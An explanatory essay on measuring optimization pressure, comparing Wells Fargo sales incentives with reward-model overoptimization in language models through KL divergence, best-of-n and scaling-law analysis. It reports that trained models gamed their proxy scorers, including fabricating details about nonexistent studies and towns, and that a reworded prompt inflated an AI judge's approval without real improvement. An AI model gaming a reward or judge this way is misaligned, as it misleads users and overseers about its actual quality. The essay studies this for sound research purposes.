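# Finding a common scale for optimization pressure across organizations and trained models

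## What is optimization pressure, and where can it be measured?

Optimization pressure is how hard a process pushes behaviour toward a higher score on some measure. The process may be a bonus plan for staff, or an algorithm that adjusts a language model until a scoring program rates its answers more highly. Researchers have studied both, but they record the pressure on people in dollars and threats of dismissal, and the pressure on models in samples, training steps and units of information. A shared scale would let us say whether a bank pushed its staff as hard as a training run pushed a model. Bits measure information across very different contexts, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post that reviews several candidate measures, raises the question of whether optimization could have a similar scale.

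The retail arm of Wells Fargo, a large US bank, paid branch staff partly on the number of products they sold. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors issued after a scandal over the scheme, gives the payouts for the first quarter of 2012. A banker with about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, while about eleven brought $500 and thirteen brought $800. *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* (Tayan, 2019) reports that bonuses could reach 15 to 20 percent of salary for personal bankers and 3 percent for tellers, and that a branch that missed its target carried the shortfall into the next day's goal. Over five years employees opened as many as 2 million accounts that customers had not authorized. The directors' consultants also tracked the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a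 trivial sum. That share fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, while sales goals grew harder to meet. It passed 95 percent by 2016, after the bank began policing sales more closely.

In the second case, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to write answers that another model would score highly. In each of 600 training rounds, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and the algorithm then made the higher-scoring answers more probable. Two stronger scoring models, not used in training, measured quality independently. In one run this independent measure peaked at round 370 and then stayed flat, while the training score kept rising. Across the four combinations of model and scorer, 41 to 66 percent of the final gain in training score was not matched by a gain in the independent measure. Models trained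 against one of the scorers made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in answer to 97 to 100 percent of test questions, up from 83 to 95 percent before training.

### Goodhart's law and its vocabulary

Both cases illustrate Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in full in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. Goodhart's original sentence includes the word "pressure" but doesn't indicate how to measure it.

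The *proxy* is the measured score that earns the reward, and the *true objective* is what that score is meant to stand for. At the bank, the proxy was a count of products and the true objective was, roughly, business that customers wanted. For language models, the usual proxy is a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. OpenAI explains in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law that it relies on such predictions because having humans carefully check every answer is too expensive. Experimenters often use a stronger "gold" reward model as the true objective, so "true" in these experiments means a better measurement. Wang and colleagues compared their gold model with judge models from an unrelated family, and the judges agreed with it on about 86 percent of the pairs of answers they checked.

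There are two common ways to push a model toward a higher proxy score. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. *Reinforcement learning* changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and each update is called a *training step*. Either method can lead to *overoptimization*, the stage at which the proxy still rises while the true objective falls, but this does not always happen. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) paired true and proxy rewards at random in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, and reports that the true reward fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments.

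### Measuring a change in behaviour

Behaviour before any incentive or optimization has some distribution, the *baseline*: so many accounts funded and so many not, or a probability for every answer that a model might write. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a later distribution Q lies from the baseline P:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) · ln[ Q(x) / P(x) ]

The sum runs over all outcomes x. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

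Take the bank's accounts, round the figures, and let the funded share drop from 90 to 80 percent. Then

0.80 × ln(0.80/0.90) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.10) = −0.0942 + 0.1386 = 0.0444 nats.

A drop of half that size, to 85 percent, gives 0.012 nats, so doubling the shift multiplies the divergence by more than three. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that, for small changes, KL divergence is about half the variance of the change in log-probability, so it grows roughly with the square of the shift. The divergence also depends on the direction of the shift. With the 80 percent bank as the baseline, moving to 90 percent gives 0.037 nats.

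A conspicuous change may be very small in these units. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit of its models to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style. That signal scored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins above comparable answers in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after one model's release. If one answer in a thousand contained the word before the release, and we count only whether it appears, the shift is about 0.001 nats. The result also depends on which outcomes we distinguish. Some Wells Fargo employees moved a customer's own money into a new account to make it look funded, and a measure that only separates funded from unfunded accounts would not detect this.

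### Push, movement and result

An incentive changes behaviour, which then changes the score. Researchers can therefore measure pressure as the strength of the incentive, the shift in behaviour or the gain in the score. Much of the difficulty in comparing people with models arises because researchers in different fields measure pressure at different stages.

Bonus size and stakes are part of the push. The effect of a bonus depends on how much effort and risk it takes to change behaviour, and Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, include this in a model of people who manipulate the data that an algorithm uses to assess them. In the simplest version, a worker earns b for each unit of extra score, and the effort and risk of producing x units are equivalent to losing c·x²/2. The worker's best choice is x = b/c, so halving c has the same effect as doubling b. Money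 may also be a minor part of the push. The employees who broke the rules at Wells Fargo most often blamed sales pressure, including rankings, repeated calls from managers and fear of dismissal. They blamed the bonus itself less often.

Training also applies a push to models. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the strength of the incentive is the weight of the reward relative to that penalty. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity "optimization pressure" and writes it as β, the reciprocal of the penalty's weight. In the paper's idealized account, training multiplies the baseline probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Karwowski and colleagues also measure pressure at the push, computing it from the strength of the term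 that keeps their agents from purely seeking reward.

KL divergence measures movement, but other authors also call it optimization pressure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe a cap on KL divergence as a constraint on optimization pressure. OpenAI's post treats KL divergence as the measure of how much optimization has occurred, and Gao and colleagues use it as the horizontal axis in their overoptimization experiments. In practice, researchers choose the penalty, and the divergence follows from it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes tuning the penalty's weight in safety training to reach a target divergence, with a smaller weight giving a larger divergence.

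The same push produces more movement from some baselines than from others. Under the multiplication rule above, take β = 2 and a task with two possible answers, scored 0 and 1. If the model starts out giving the higher-scoring answer half the time, training raises its share to 88 percent, a shift of 0.33 nats. If it starts at 1 percent, the share rises to about 7 percent, a shift of 0.08 nats, or about a quarter as much.

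Optimization pressure can also be measured by its result, the rise in the proxy. Some theoretical work defines optimization this way, without reference to any mechanism. Majka and El-Mhamdi model it by looking only at cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold, and then raising the threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes counting the possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved; the smaller their share of all outcomes, the stronger the optimization. This kind of measure can agree with a measure of how far behavior has moved. If a procedure keeps drawing answers until one lands in the top 5 percent by score, the KL divergence from the original distribution is the negative logarithm of that share, ln 20, or about 3 nats. At Wells Fargo, behavior changed a lot while the score barely rose. According to Tayan, the unauthorized accounts raised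 the bank's reported number of products per household by at most 0.02, and some 5,300 people lost their jobs over the conduct. Staff also held back account openings in December so that they would count toward a January sales campaign, which raised the January figure without adding any sales.

Sample count, training steps and years under a target are harder to place. They measure search or exposure, meaning how many attempts a process made or how long it ran. Drawing 256 answers and keeping the best can shift a model's output by at most about 4.5 nats, but the shift is zero if the reward model gives every answer the same score. A count of training steps omits the penalty applied during them. When Wang and colleagues loosened the penalty in an exploratory run, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under two much tighter settings. *Optimizing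 the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) separates such budgets from behavioural change for a similar reason, noting that one line added to a model's instructions may change its behaviour a great deal and a long addition hardly at all. Years are also hard to compare. The bank's staff worked under sales targets for seven years, from 2005 to 2012, but the targets were rising, so a year at the end was not the same exposure as a year at the start.

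A chart that plots bonus size for employees beside KL divergence for models compares a cause in one domain with an effect in the other. Suppose two banks both offer an $800 bonus. At one, supervisors call every new customer, and the funded share slips from 90 to 89 percent. At the other, nobody checks, and it falls from 90 to 80. The bonuses are equal, but the KL divergence from the original 90 percent is 0.0005 nats at the first bank and 0.044 at the second, about eighty times as large. A curve of gaming against bonus size includes how readily staff change their behaviour, whereas a curve of gaming against KL divergence starts after behaviour has changed. If the bank's curve were steeper, the sales measure might be flawed, or bankers might simply respond quickly to money. A like-for-like comparison would set the bonus against the weight of the reward in training, or the shift in staff behaviour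 against the model's KL divergence.

### Three kinds of scale

Two measurements taken at the same point of the chain may still support different arithmetic. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), still the usual starting point, classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An *ordinal* scale fixes only order. For example, the stakes of a reprimand, a lost bonus and a dismissal could be numbered 1, 2 and 3, or equally 1, 10 and 50. On an *interval* scale, the distances between values have meaning but the zero is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius. Reward-model scores are usually of this kind, since adding 5 to every score changes no comparison between answers, so a score of 4 is not twice a score of 2. Wahi points out that the gap between a proxy and the true reward also changes with the proxy's units and offset. A *ratio* scale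 has a true zero, and only its unit is arbitrary. Stevens's examples include counts and periods of time, which cover samples, training steps and years under a target, and dollars and KL divergence also qualify.

However, a ratio scale of money is not automatically a ratio scale of pressure. An $800 payout is 3.2 times a $250 payout, but it does not necessarily push a banker 3.2 times as hard. Similarly, going from best-of-16 to best-of-256 multiplies the number of samples by 16, but raises the maximum shift in the model's output from about 1.8 to 4.5 nats, a factor of only 2.5.

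## Does KL divergence put different ways of optimizing a model on one scale?

The KL divergences of 1.8 nats for best-of-16 and 4.5 nats for best-of-256 come from a formula that depends only on n, so experimenters can place a best-of-n run on a KL axis without inspecting the model. For reinforcement learning, they have to estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the trained model and comparing the probabilities that the original and trained models assign to those answers. Both results are in nats, but ten nats of best-of-n sampling may not involve as much optimization as ten nats of reinforcement learning.

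### From a sample count to nats

The formula follows from looking at ranks instead of scores. Let u be the share of the baseline model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n answers do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, against 1 for a single draw, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

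KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because the remaining integral equals −1/n. Picking a random answer from the top 1/n of the distribution would give a divergence of ln n nats. Best-of-n is slightly less selective, because the answer it picks sometimes falls outside the top 1/n, and its divergence is lower by just under one nat when n is large.

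| n | ln n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 256 | 5.55 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.0 |

In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per question to reach the same divergence. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 takes sixty times as much computation and adds only about four nats.

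Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the best-of-n formula is exact when every answer has its own score and the scores form a continuous distribution without gaps. With a finite set of possible answers, it is only an upper bound. Many earlier papers had treated it as an equality, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, disproved using a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-4 returns the worse answer one time in sixteen, which is a shift of 0.46 nats, but the formula gives 0.64. The shift can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples we draw, while the formula's value keeps growing with the number of samples.

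The same thing happens whenever the top-scoring answer is already common. If a model gives that answer one time in five, no amount of sampling can raise the KL divergence above ln 5, about 1.6 nats. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. At n = 256, the error therefore stays below 0.01 nats if no answer is more likely than about 1 in 13 million. That condition usually holds for answers several sentences long but not for one-word answers.

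### Two methods, two equations

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by reinforcement learning.

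One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy's favourite was "A sponge", which the gold model also liked (0.48, where the original model averages zero). Out of a hundred, the proxy preferred an answer about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90 and its gold score −0.34. Single questions are erratic, and at 30,000 samples the winner on this one had a good gold score again. Averaged over many questions, however, the gold score follows a smooth curve. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, the fitted equations are:

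best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. Under the first equation, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, and the gain falls to zero at 25 nats. The same values in the second equation would put the peak near 3,000 nats, so the same coefficient can't be compared directly between the two methods. The second equation has an infinite slope at the origin, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails there.

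They chose both equations by trying out different forms, which would normally be a reason for caution. But they chose the best-of-n form when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the curve fitted to that data predicted the scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

KL divergence worked well as a scale within one method. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL. When the experimenters varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved in KL, regardless of the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

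KL divergence worked badly as a common scale for reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods search. Best-of-n only picks among answers the original model already gives, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous one, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Despite the larger KL, the gold score peaked higher under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. The two methods' curves also looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL.

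"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods, for two reasons. OpenAI also writes that "not all nats are equal." The first reason is that changes unrelated to the reward raise KL. Suppose a model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and after training always writes "Sure". That adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of KL, slightly more than best-of-4 selection does, even if the scorer rates the two words equally. The second reason is that small, well-aimed changes barely raise KL. Raising the probability of a harmful answer from one in a thousand to one in a hundred adds only 0.014 nats.

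The difference between the two equations is weaker evidence than the difference in KL. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score, they found that the reinforcement-learning equation fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning equation. At the same penalty setting, IPO generally moved less than the other two methods, and the smallest model moved much further than the larger ones.

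### How much gain can a nat buy?

More theoretical work derives the largest gain in score that a given KL divergence allows. Aouad and colleagues prove that if baseline scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a shift of K nats from the baseline can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K).

Let P be the baseline and Q the distribution after optimization. For any function f of the answers,

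E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln E_P[e^f]

where E_Q and E_P are averages under Q and P. To see why, multiply each baseline probability by e^f and rescale, which gives a third distribution, P_f. Writing out the definition of KL divergence yields KL(Q ‖ P_f) = KL(Q ‖ P) − E_Q[f] + ln E_P[e^f], and no KL divergence is negative.

Now let R be the score and μ its baseline average, and choose f = t(R − μ) for some positive number t. For a normal distribution, E_P[e^f] equals e^(t²σ²/2). If Δ is the gain in average score and the shift is at most K nats, the inequality becomes t·Δ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

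Δ ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2

This holds for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). In the full version, the optimizer receives a set of preference comparisons before it chooses an answer. Aouad and colleagues apply the same inequality to the joint distribution of scores, comparisons and choices, whose divergence equals the average divergence of the choices.

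The ceiling on the gain is 1.1 standard deviations at a KL of 0.64 nats, 3.0 at 4.5 nats and 4.5 at 10 nats. An optimizer already at the ceiling needs at least four times the KL to double its gain. Mroueh proves the same limit for any score whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and writes that it "can not be broken with a better algorithm." Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) show in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that scores within a fixed range also obey a square-root limit.

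Tilting and best-of-n selection, done perfectly, both come close to this ceiling and lie on almost the same curve of gain against KL. *Tilting* is the multiplication rule of idealized reinforcement learning. With normally distributed scores, tilting by e^(β × reward) raises the average by βσ² at a distance of β²σ²/2 nats, which meets the ceiling exactly. Best-of-n falls slightly short, since the best of 256 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, where the ceiling is 3.02, and the best of 60,000 averages 4.27, where the ceiling is 4.47. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a variant of best-of-n in which the number of samples is random, and finds that its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the ideal tilted policy's.

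Aouad and colleagues add a second limit. A proxy trained on M comparisons contains limited information about the true objective, and they prove that this caps the true gain at σ√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The lower of the two limits applies, so past a certain KL, further optimization can bring no more true gain without more data.

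Their experiments test the data limit. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. For each proxy they found the highest gold score that optimization could reach, and checked whether this peak grew with the square root of ln M. With clean labels it did, for both best-of-n and tilting:

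| Proxy size (parameters) | R² for best-of-n | R² for tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 4 billion | 0.972 | 0.970 |

R² is the share of the variation that the fitted curve explains. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, R² for the two smaller proxies fell to between 0.947 and 0.963. The fits distinguish a slow, logarithmic kind of growth from growth in proportion to M or its square root. They are weaker evidence for the exact form, because for the smallest proxy plain ln M fitted almost as well (0.990), and slightly better with noisy labels. The theory also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but they were skewed toward low values on all four prompts that the researchers plotted.

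### Do the two papers conflict?

Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL divergence, while Aouad and colleagues fit one law to two methods. The results are compatible because σ√(2K) is an upper bound on the gain from K nats, and a real training run may gain much less.

Suppose a reinforcement-learning run moves a model 10 nats and raises a normally distributed proxy score by 2 standard deviations. The maximum gain at 10 nats is about 4.5 standard deviations, so the run is within the bound. By the same formula, a gain of 2 standard deviations requires at least 2²/2 = 2 nats. By the identity used in the proof, the other 8 nats are exactly the divergence between the run's final policy and the tilted policy with the same gain. They measure changes that did not raise the average score, such as the switch from "Certainly" to "Sure". Gao and colleagues observed that real reinforcement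 learning accumulates such changes.

The experiments by Aouad and colleagues couldn't have detected this, because their tilting reweights a fixed pool of 8,192 answers per prompt from the original model instead of training a model by reinforcement learning. The reweighting uses only the proxy score, so two answers with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, and the policy can't drift in directions that the proxy ignores. Aouad and colleagues list tests with actual policy training as future work. Their fits also relate the peak gold score to the amount of preference data, so they don't measure how much gain each method gets from a given number of nats.

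The ceiling also doesn't explain overoptimization. It rises with K and then levels off once the data limit applies, whereas the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments peaked and then fell. The fall depends on the proxy's errors, which KL divergence doesn't measure.

A KL value therefore sets an upper limit on how much a model's score could have risen, whichever method was used. For example, a model 2 nats from its baseline can't have gained more than 2 standard deviations on a score with normal tails. But two models that are both at 10 nats weren't necessarily pushed equally hard toward the proxy.

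### Distance and exposure to gaming

Even two perfectly efficient methods at the same distance may differ in how much gaming they produce. Wahi compares three ways of changing a model's output: training its weights, selecting among its answers, and rewriting its prompt. Wahi uses an example with three possible answers to show that a method that can move the model further can't necessarily exploit the proxy more.

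The baseline gives each of three answers probability 1/3. The true reward is always 0, but the proxy gives the second answer a score of 1, so the average gap between proxy and true reward equals the probability of the second answer. One method can either keep the baseline or move to the probabilities (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), a KL divergence of 0.280 nats from the baseline. Another can keep the baseline or move to (0.333, 0.4, 0.267), a divergence of 0.013 nats. The first method's maximum divergence is about twenty times as large, but its largest possible gap is the baseline's 1/3, because moving makes the second answer less likely. The second method can reach a gap of 0.4.

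A five-answer example, also from Wahi, shows the effect on the true reward. The baseline earns a true reward of 0.31, mostly because half its answers are of a worthless kind. One proxy overrates two poor answers that are rare. Selecting the best of eight answers by this proxy raises the true reward to 0.68, with a shift of 1.1 nats, calculated from the stated probabilities. With much larger samples, the rarest answer wins increasingly often and the true reward falls toward 0.10. Another proxy overrates the common worthless answer. Optimizing for it in a restricted way, meant to resemble prompting, lowers the true reward to 0.04 with a shift of only 0.44 nats. This smaller shift is enough because the baseline already gives the overrated answer often.

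Rewriting a prompt can also exploit a proxy. In one working system, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

KL divergence does limit how much the gap between proxy and true reward can widen. Wahi shows that if the proxy's error on any single answer lies within a range of width W, a shift of K nats changes the average gap by at most W√(K/2). In the three-answer example, W is 1. The method with the smaller shift could have widened the gap by at most 0.082, and it widened it by 0.067. The method with the larger shift could have widened the gap by up to 0.37, but it narrowed it. Methods can be ranked by their worst possible gap in one case, when the stronger method can produce everything the weaker one can. Whether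 training can produce everything that prompting can depends on the model and budget.

### When extreme scores are not rare enough

Both σ√(2K) and W√(K/2) apply only when extreme values are very rare or impossible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, they prove that for any heavy-tailed score, there are policies with an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like.

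If the baseline's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score a lot with little KL divergence by occasionally producing very high scores. Suppose the chance that a baseline answer scores above x is 1/x², for x of at least 1, so that the average is 2. A new policy scores above 1,000 once in a hundred answers, where the baseline does so once in a million, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is about 22, and its KL divergence from the baseline is 0.08 nats. Another policy scores above a million once in 100,000 answers. Its average is also about 22, but its KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. If the baseline's scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 20 would take at least 200 nats.

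Optimizing a proxy under a KL penalty may not improve true quality at all. If the proxy's error has heavy tails and true quality has light ones, a policy with a very small KL divergence from the baseline can score arbitrarily high on the proxy while its true quality stays close to the baseline's. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

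Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, the larger reward model's scores were approximately normal. They also searched for strings that this model would overrate, but those they found had modest scores and were extraordinarily improbable. A policy that used the best of them in 1 percent of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, more than best-of-60,000 sampling, and would gain only about 0.02 points of reward. They add that policies with tiny KL and huge scores are one family among many, and that training may not find them. Still, heavy tails are common in real-world quantities, and Kwa and colleagues expect that future reward signals could have them. A reward based on sales or revenue is more likely to have heavy tails than the output of a reward model.

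*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post that grew into the heavy-tail paper, points to a different measure of distance, *chi-squared divergence*. Cassidy Laidlaw has proved that the gap between proxy and true reward stays bounded if the two are sufficiently correlated under the baseline and the policy's chi-squared divergence from the baseline is limited. This divergence is the sum of Q(x)²/P(x) over all outcomes, minus 1, and it weights large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does. It is about 100 for both of the policies above. Best-of-200 sampling also has a chi-squared divergence of about 100, by a formula in Mroueh's paper, and its KL divergence is 4.3 nats. The exploits therefore involve about as much optimization as picking the best of 200 answers when measured by chi-squared divergence, but almost none when measured by KL.

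## What can the shapes of two curves show when their axes differ?

Suppose a bank plots the true value of its new business against the size of the bonus, and a laboratory plots a model's gold score against KL divergence. Both curves rise, peak and fall. There is no agreed conversion between dollars and nats, but someone might still compare the shapes and find that one curve peaks earlier, falls faster, or fits a quadratic where the other fits a logarithm. Some of these differences reflect how the bank and the model behave, while others depend only on the scale chosen for the horizontal axis.

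### Which claims survive a change of scale?

Inches and centimetres represent length equally well. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens concluded from such cases that we should use only statistics that stay the same when we switch between legitimate scales. From 1971, Krantz and colleagues built a general theory on similar ideas. Their theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, maps relations among objects, such as one rod being longer than another, to relations among numbers. Assumptions about the objects determine which changes of scale are allowed. A claim is *meaningful* if no allowed change affects whether it is true. "60°C is twice as hot as 30°C" fails this test, because the same temperatures are 140°F and 86°F.

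A claim about temperature differences can hold in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. In *Measurement and Meaning in Biology*, Houle, Pélabon and colleagues (2011) give the example of a temperature that rises from 8 to 10°C in one hour and to 11°C in the next. It rises twice as fast in the first hour, and the same is true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 46.4, 50 and 51.8. The paper also lists published claims that depend on the choice of scale. One index of concern for Canadian birds averaged ordinal ratings of abundance, range and decline, although the steps of an ordinal rating have no fixed size. Another study reported a negative correlation between climate and the variability of caribou and musk ox numbers, but changing the units of abundance could reverse the correlation.

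One of their examples applies directly to KL divergence. Biologists often treat length, area and volume as interchangeable measures of body size, so they accept raising a measurement to a power. The difference between 5 and 1 is larger than the difference between 10 and 7, but squaring the numbers reverses the order, because the differences become 24 and 51. Converting Gao and colleagues' d axis to a KL axis also squares every value.

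Houle and colleagues stress that the scale type depends on the question as well as the measurement. If female guppies choose mates by length, then length has a ratio scale in a study of mate choice, but not in a study of "size", where volume would serve just as well. Similarly, KL divergence has a ratio scale as a measure of movement, but as a measure of optimization pressure it is not obviously better than its square root or the logarithm of the sample count. We know only that pressure increases with the number of samples and, for a given bank, with the size of the bonus, so any relabelling that keeps this order is permissible.

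Statisticians disagree about how strictly to apply such rules. *Measured Inference* describes Marcus-Roberts and Roberts's intermediate position that researchers may calculate any statistic, but only meaningful hypotheses are of scientific interest. Even this position excludes many comparisons of curve shapes.

### One curve on four axes

With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n equation gives a gain in gold score of d(1 − 0.2d). The table shows this same curve on four possible axes.

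| Gain in gold score | d | KL (nats) | ln n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 1.25 (peak) | 2.5 | 6.25 | 7.2 | 1,400 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 16 | 17 | 24 million |
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 26 | 2 × 10¹¹ |

The curve is a symmetric arch when plotted against d. Its decline is three times as long as its rise when plotted against KL, about 2.6 times as long against ln n, and about 140 million times as long against n. On a chart 30 centimetres wide with n on the horizontal axis, the peak would be two nanometres from the left edge, and the rest of the curve would be a descent that gradually flattens.

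A reader might conclude from the first chart alone that overoptimization undoes the gains as quickly as they came, or from the last alone that the gains come almost at once and fade very slowly. Gao and colleagues chose d because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, and they space the horizontal axes of their charts accordingly. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns the geometry of probability distributions, not how much harder best-of-1,400 pushes a model than best-of-6.

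### Making two curves coincide

Suppose a hypothetical curve for the bank in which the gain in true value rises in a straight line from zero at no bonus to 1.25 at a $600 bonus, then drops in a straight line to zero at $800. This lopsided tent, with its slow rise and steep fall, looks nothing like the arch.

We can turn the bank's tent into the model's arch by matching points of equal height. On the way up, the bank's gain reaches 0.8 at $384 and the model's reaches it at d = 1, so we relabel $384 as 1. The peak at $600 becomes 2.5. On the way down, the bank's gain is 0.8 at $672, which becomes 4, and $800 becomes 5. Relabeling every bonus this way makes the tent match the arch exactly, and larger bonuses always receive larger labels.

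The same procedure works for any two continuous curves that rise steadily to a peak and then fall steadily, if they start, peak and end at the same heights. If the vertical units also differ, we can choose a zero and a unit for each curve so that their starts and peaks match. The only number left to compare is then the fall after the peak as a share of the rise before it. That number depends on where the experimenters stopped.

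Relabelling the horizontal axis can't create or remove a peak or change its height. So when Gao and colleagues report that the gold score peaked higher under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, their claim doesn't depend on KL being a good measure of pressure. Relabelling also doesn't change the order of events. If customers begin to complain before the true value of new business peaks, they do so whether we plot dollars, the logarithm of dollars or ranks.

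The location of the peak, the speed of the decline and the curvature all depend on the horizontal axis. In the arch, which is plotted against d, the first 0.45 of the fall takes 1.5 units and the remaining 0.8 takes only 1 unit, so the decline speeds up. Plotted against the number of samples, n, the first part takes 24 million samples and the second about 200 billion, so the decline slows down. The arch bends downward throughout, while the same curve plotted against n bends upward from just after the peak.

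The distinction between a quadratic and a logarithmic curve also depends on the axis. With α = 0.958 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning equation, d(α − β·ln d), peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, like the quadratic curve, but returns to zero at d = 6.8 instead of 5. If we relabel 6.8 as 5 and adjust the points in between to match, the logarithmic curve becomes the quadratic one. Gao and colleagues could compare the two equations because they plotted both against KL, so the difference they found is specific to that axis. Even on that axis, changing a single exponent can turn one form into a close approximation of the other. They also tried d(α − β·d^γ) for reinforcement learning, which is the best-of-n equation when γ = 1 and approximates the logarithmic one when γ is small. The best fits had small γ, but Gao and colleagues preferred the logarithmic form because it has one fewer parameter.

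### Aligning a whole family of curves

Aligning a single pair of curves proves nothing, because some relabelling always does it. But if the bank ran its bonus scheme under several levels of checking, and one relabelling of the bonus turned all the resulting curves into quadratics, that would be a real finding. Fitting the first curve fixes the relabelling, so the others could fail to fit.

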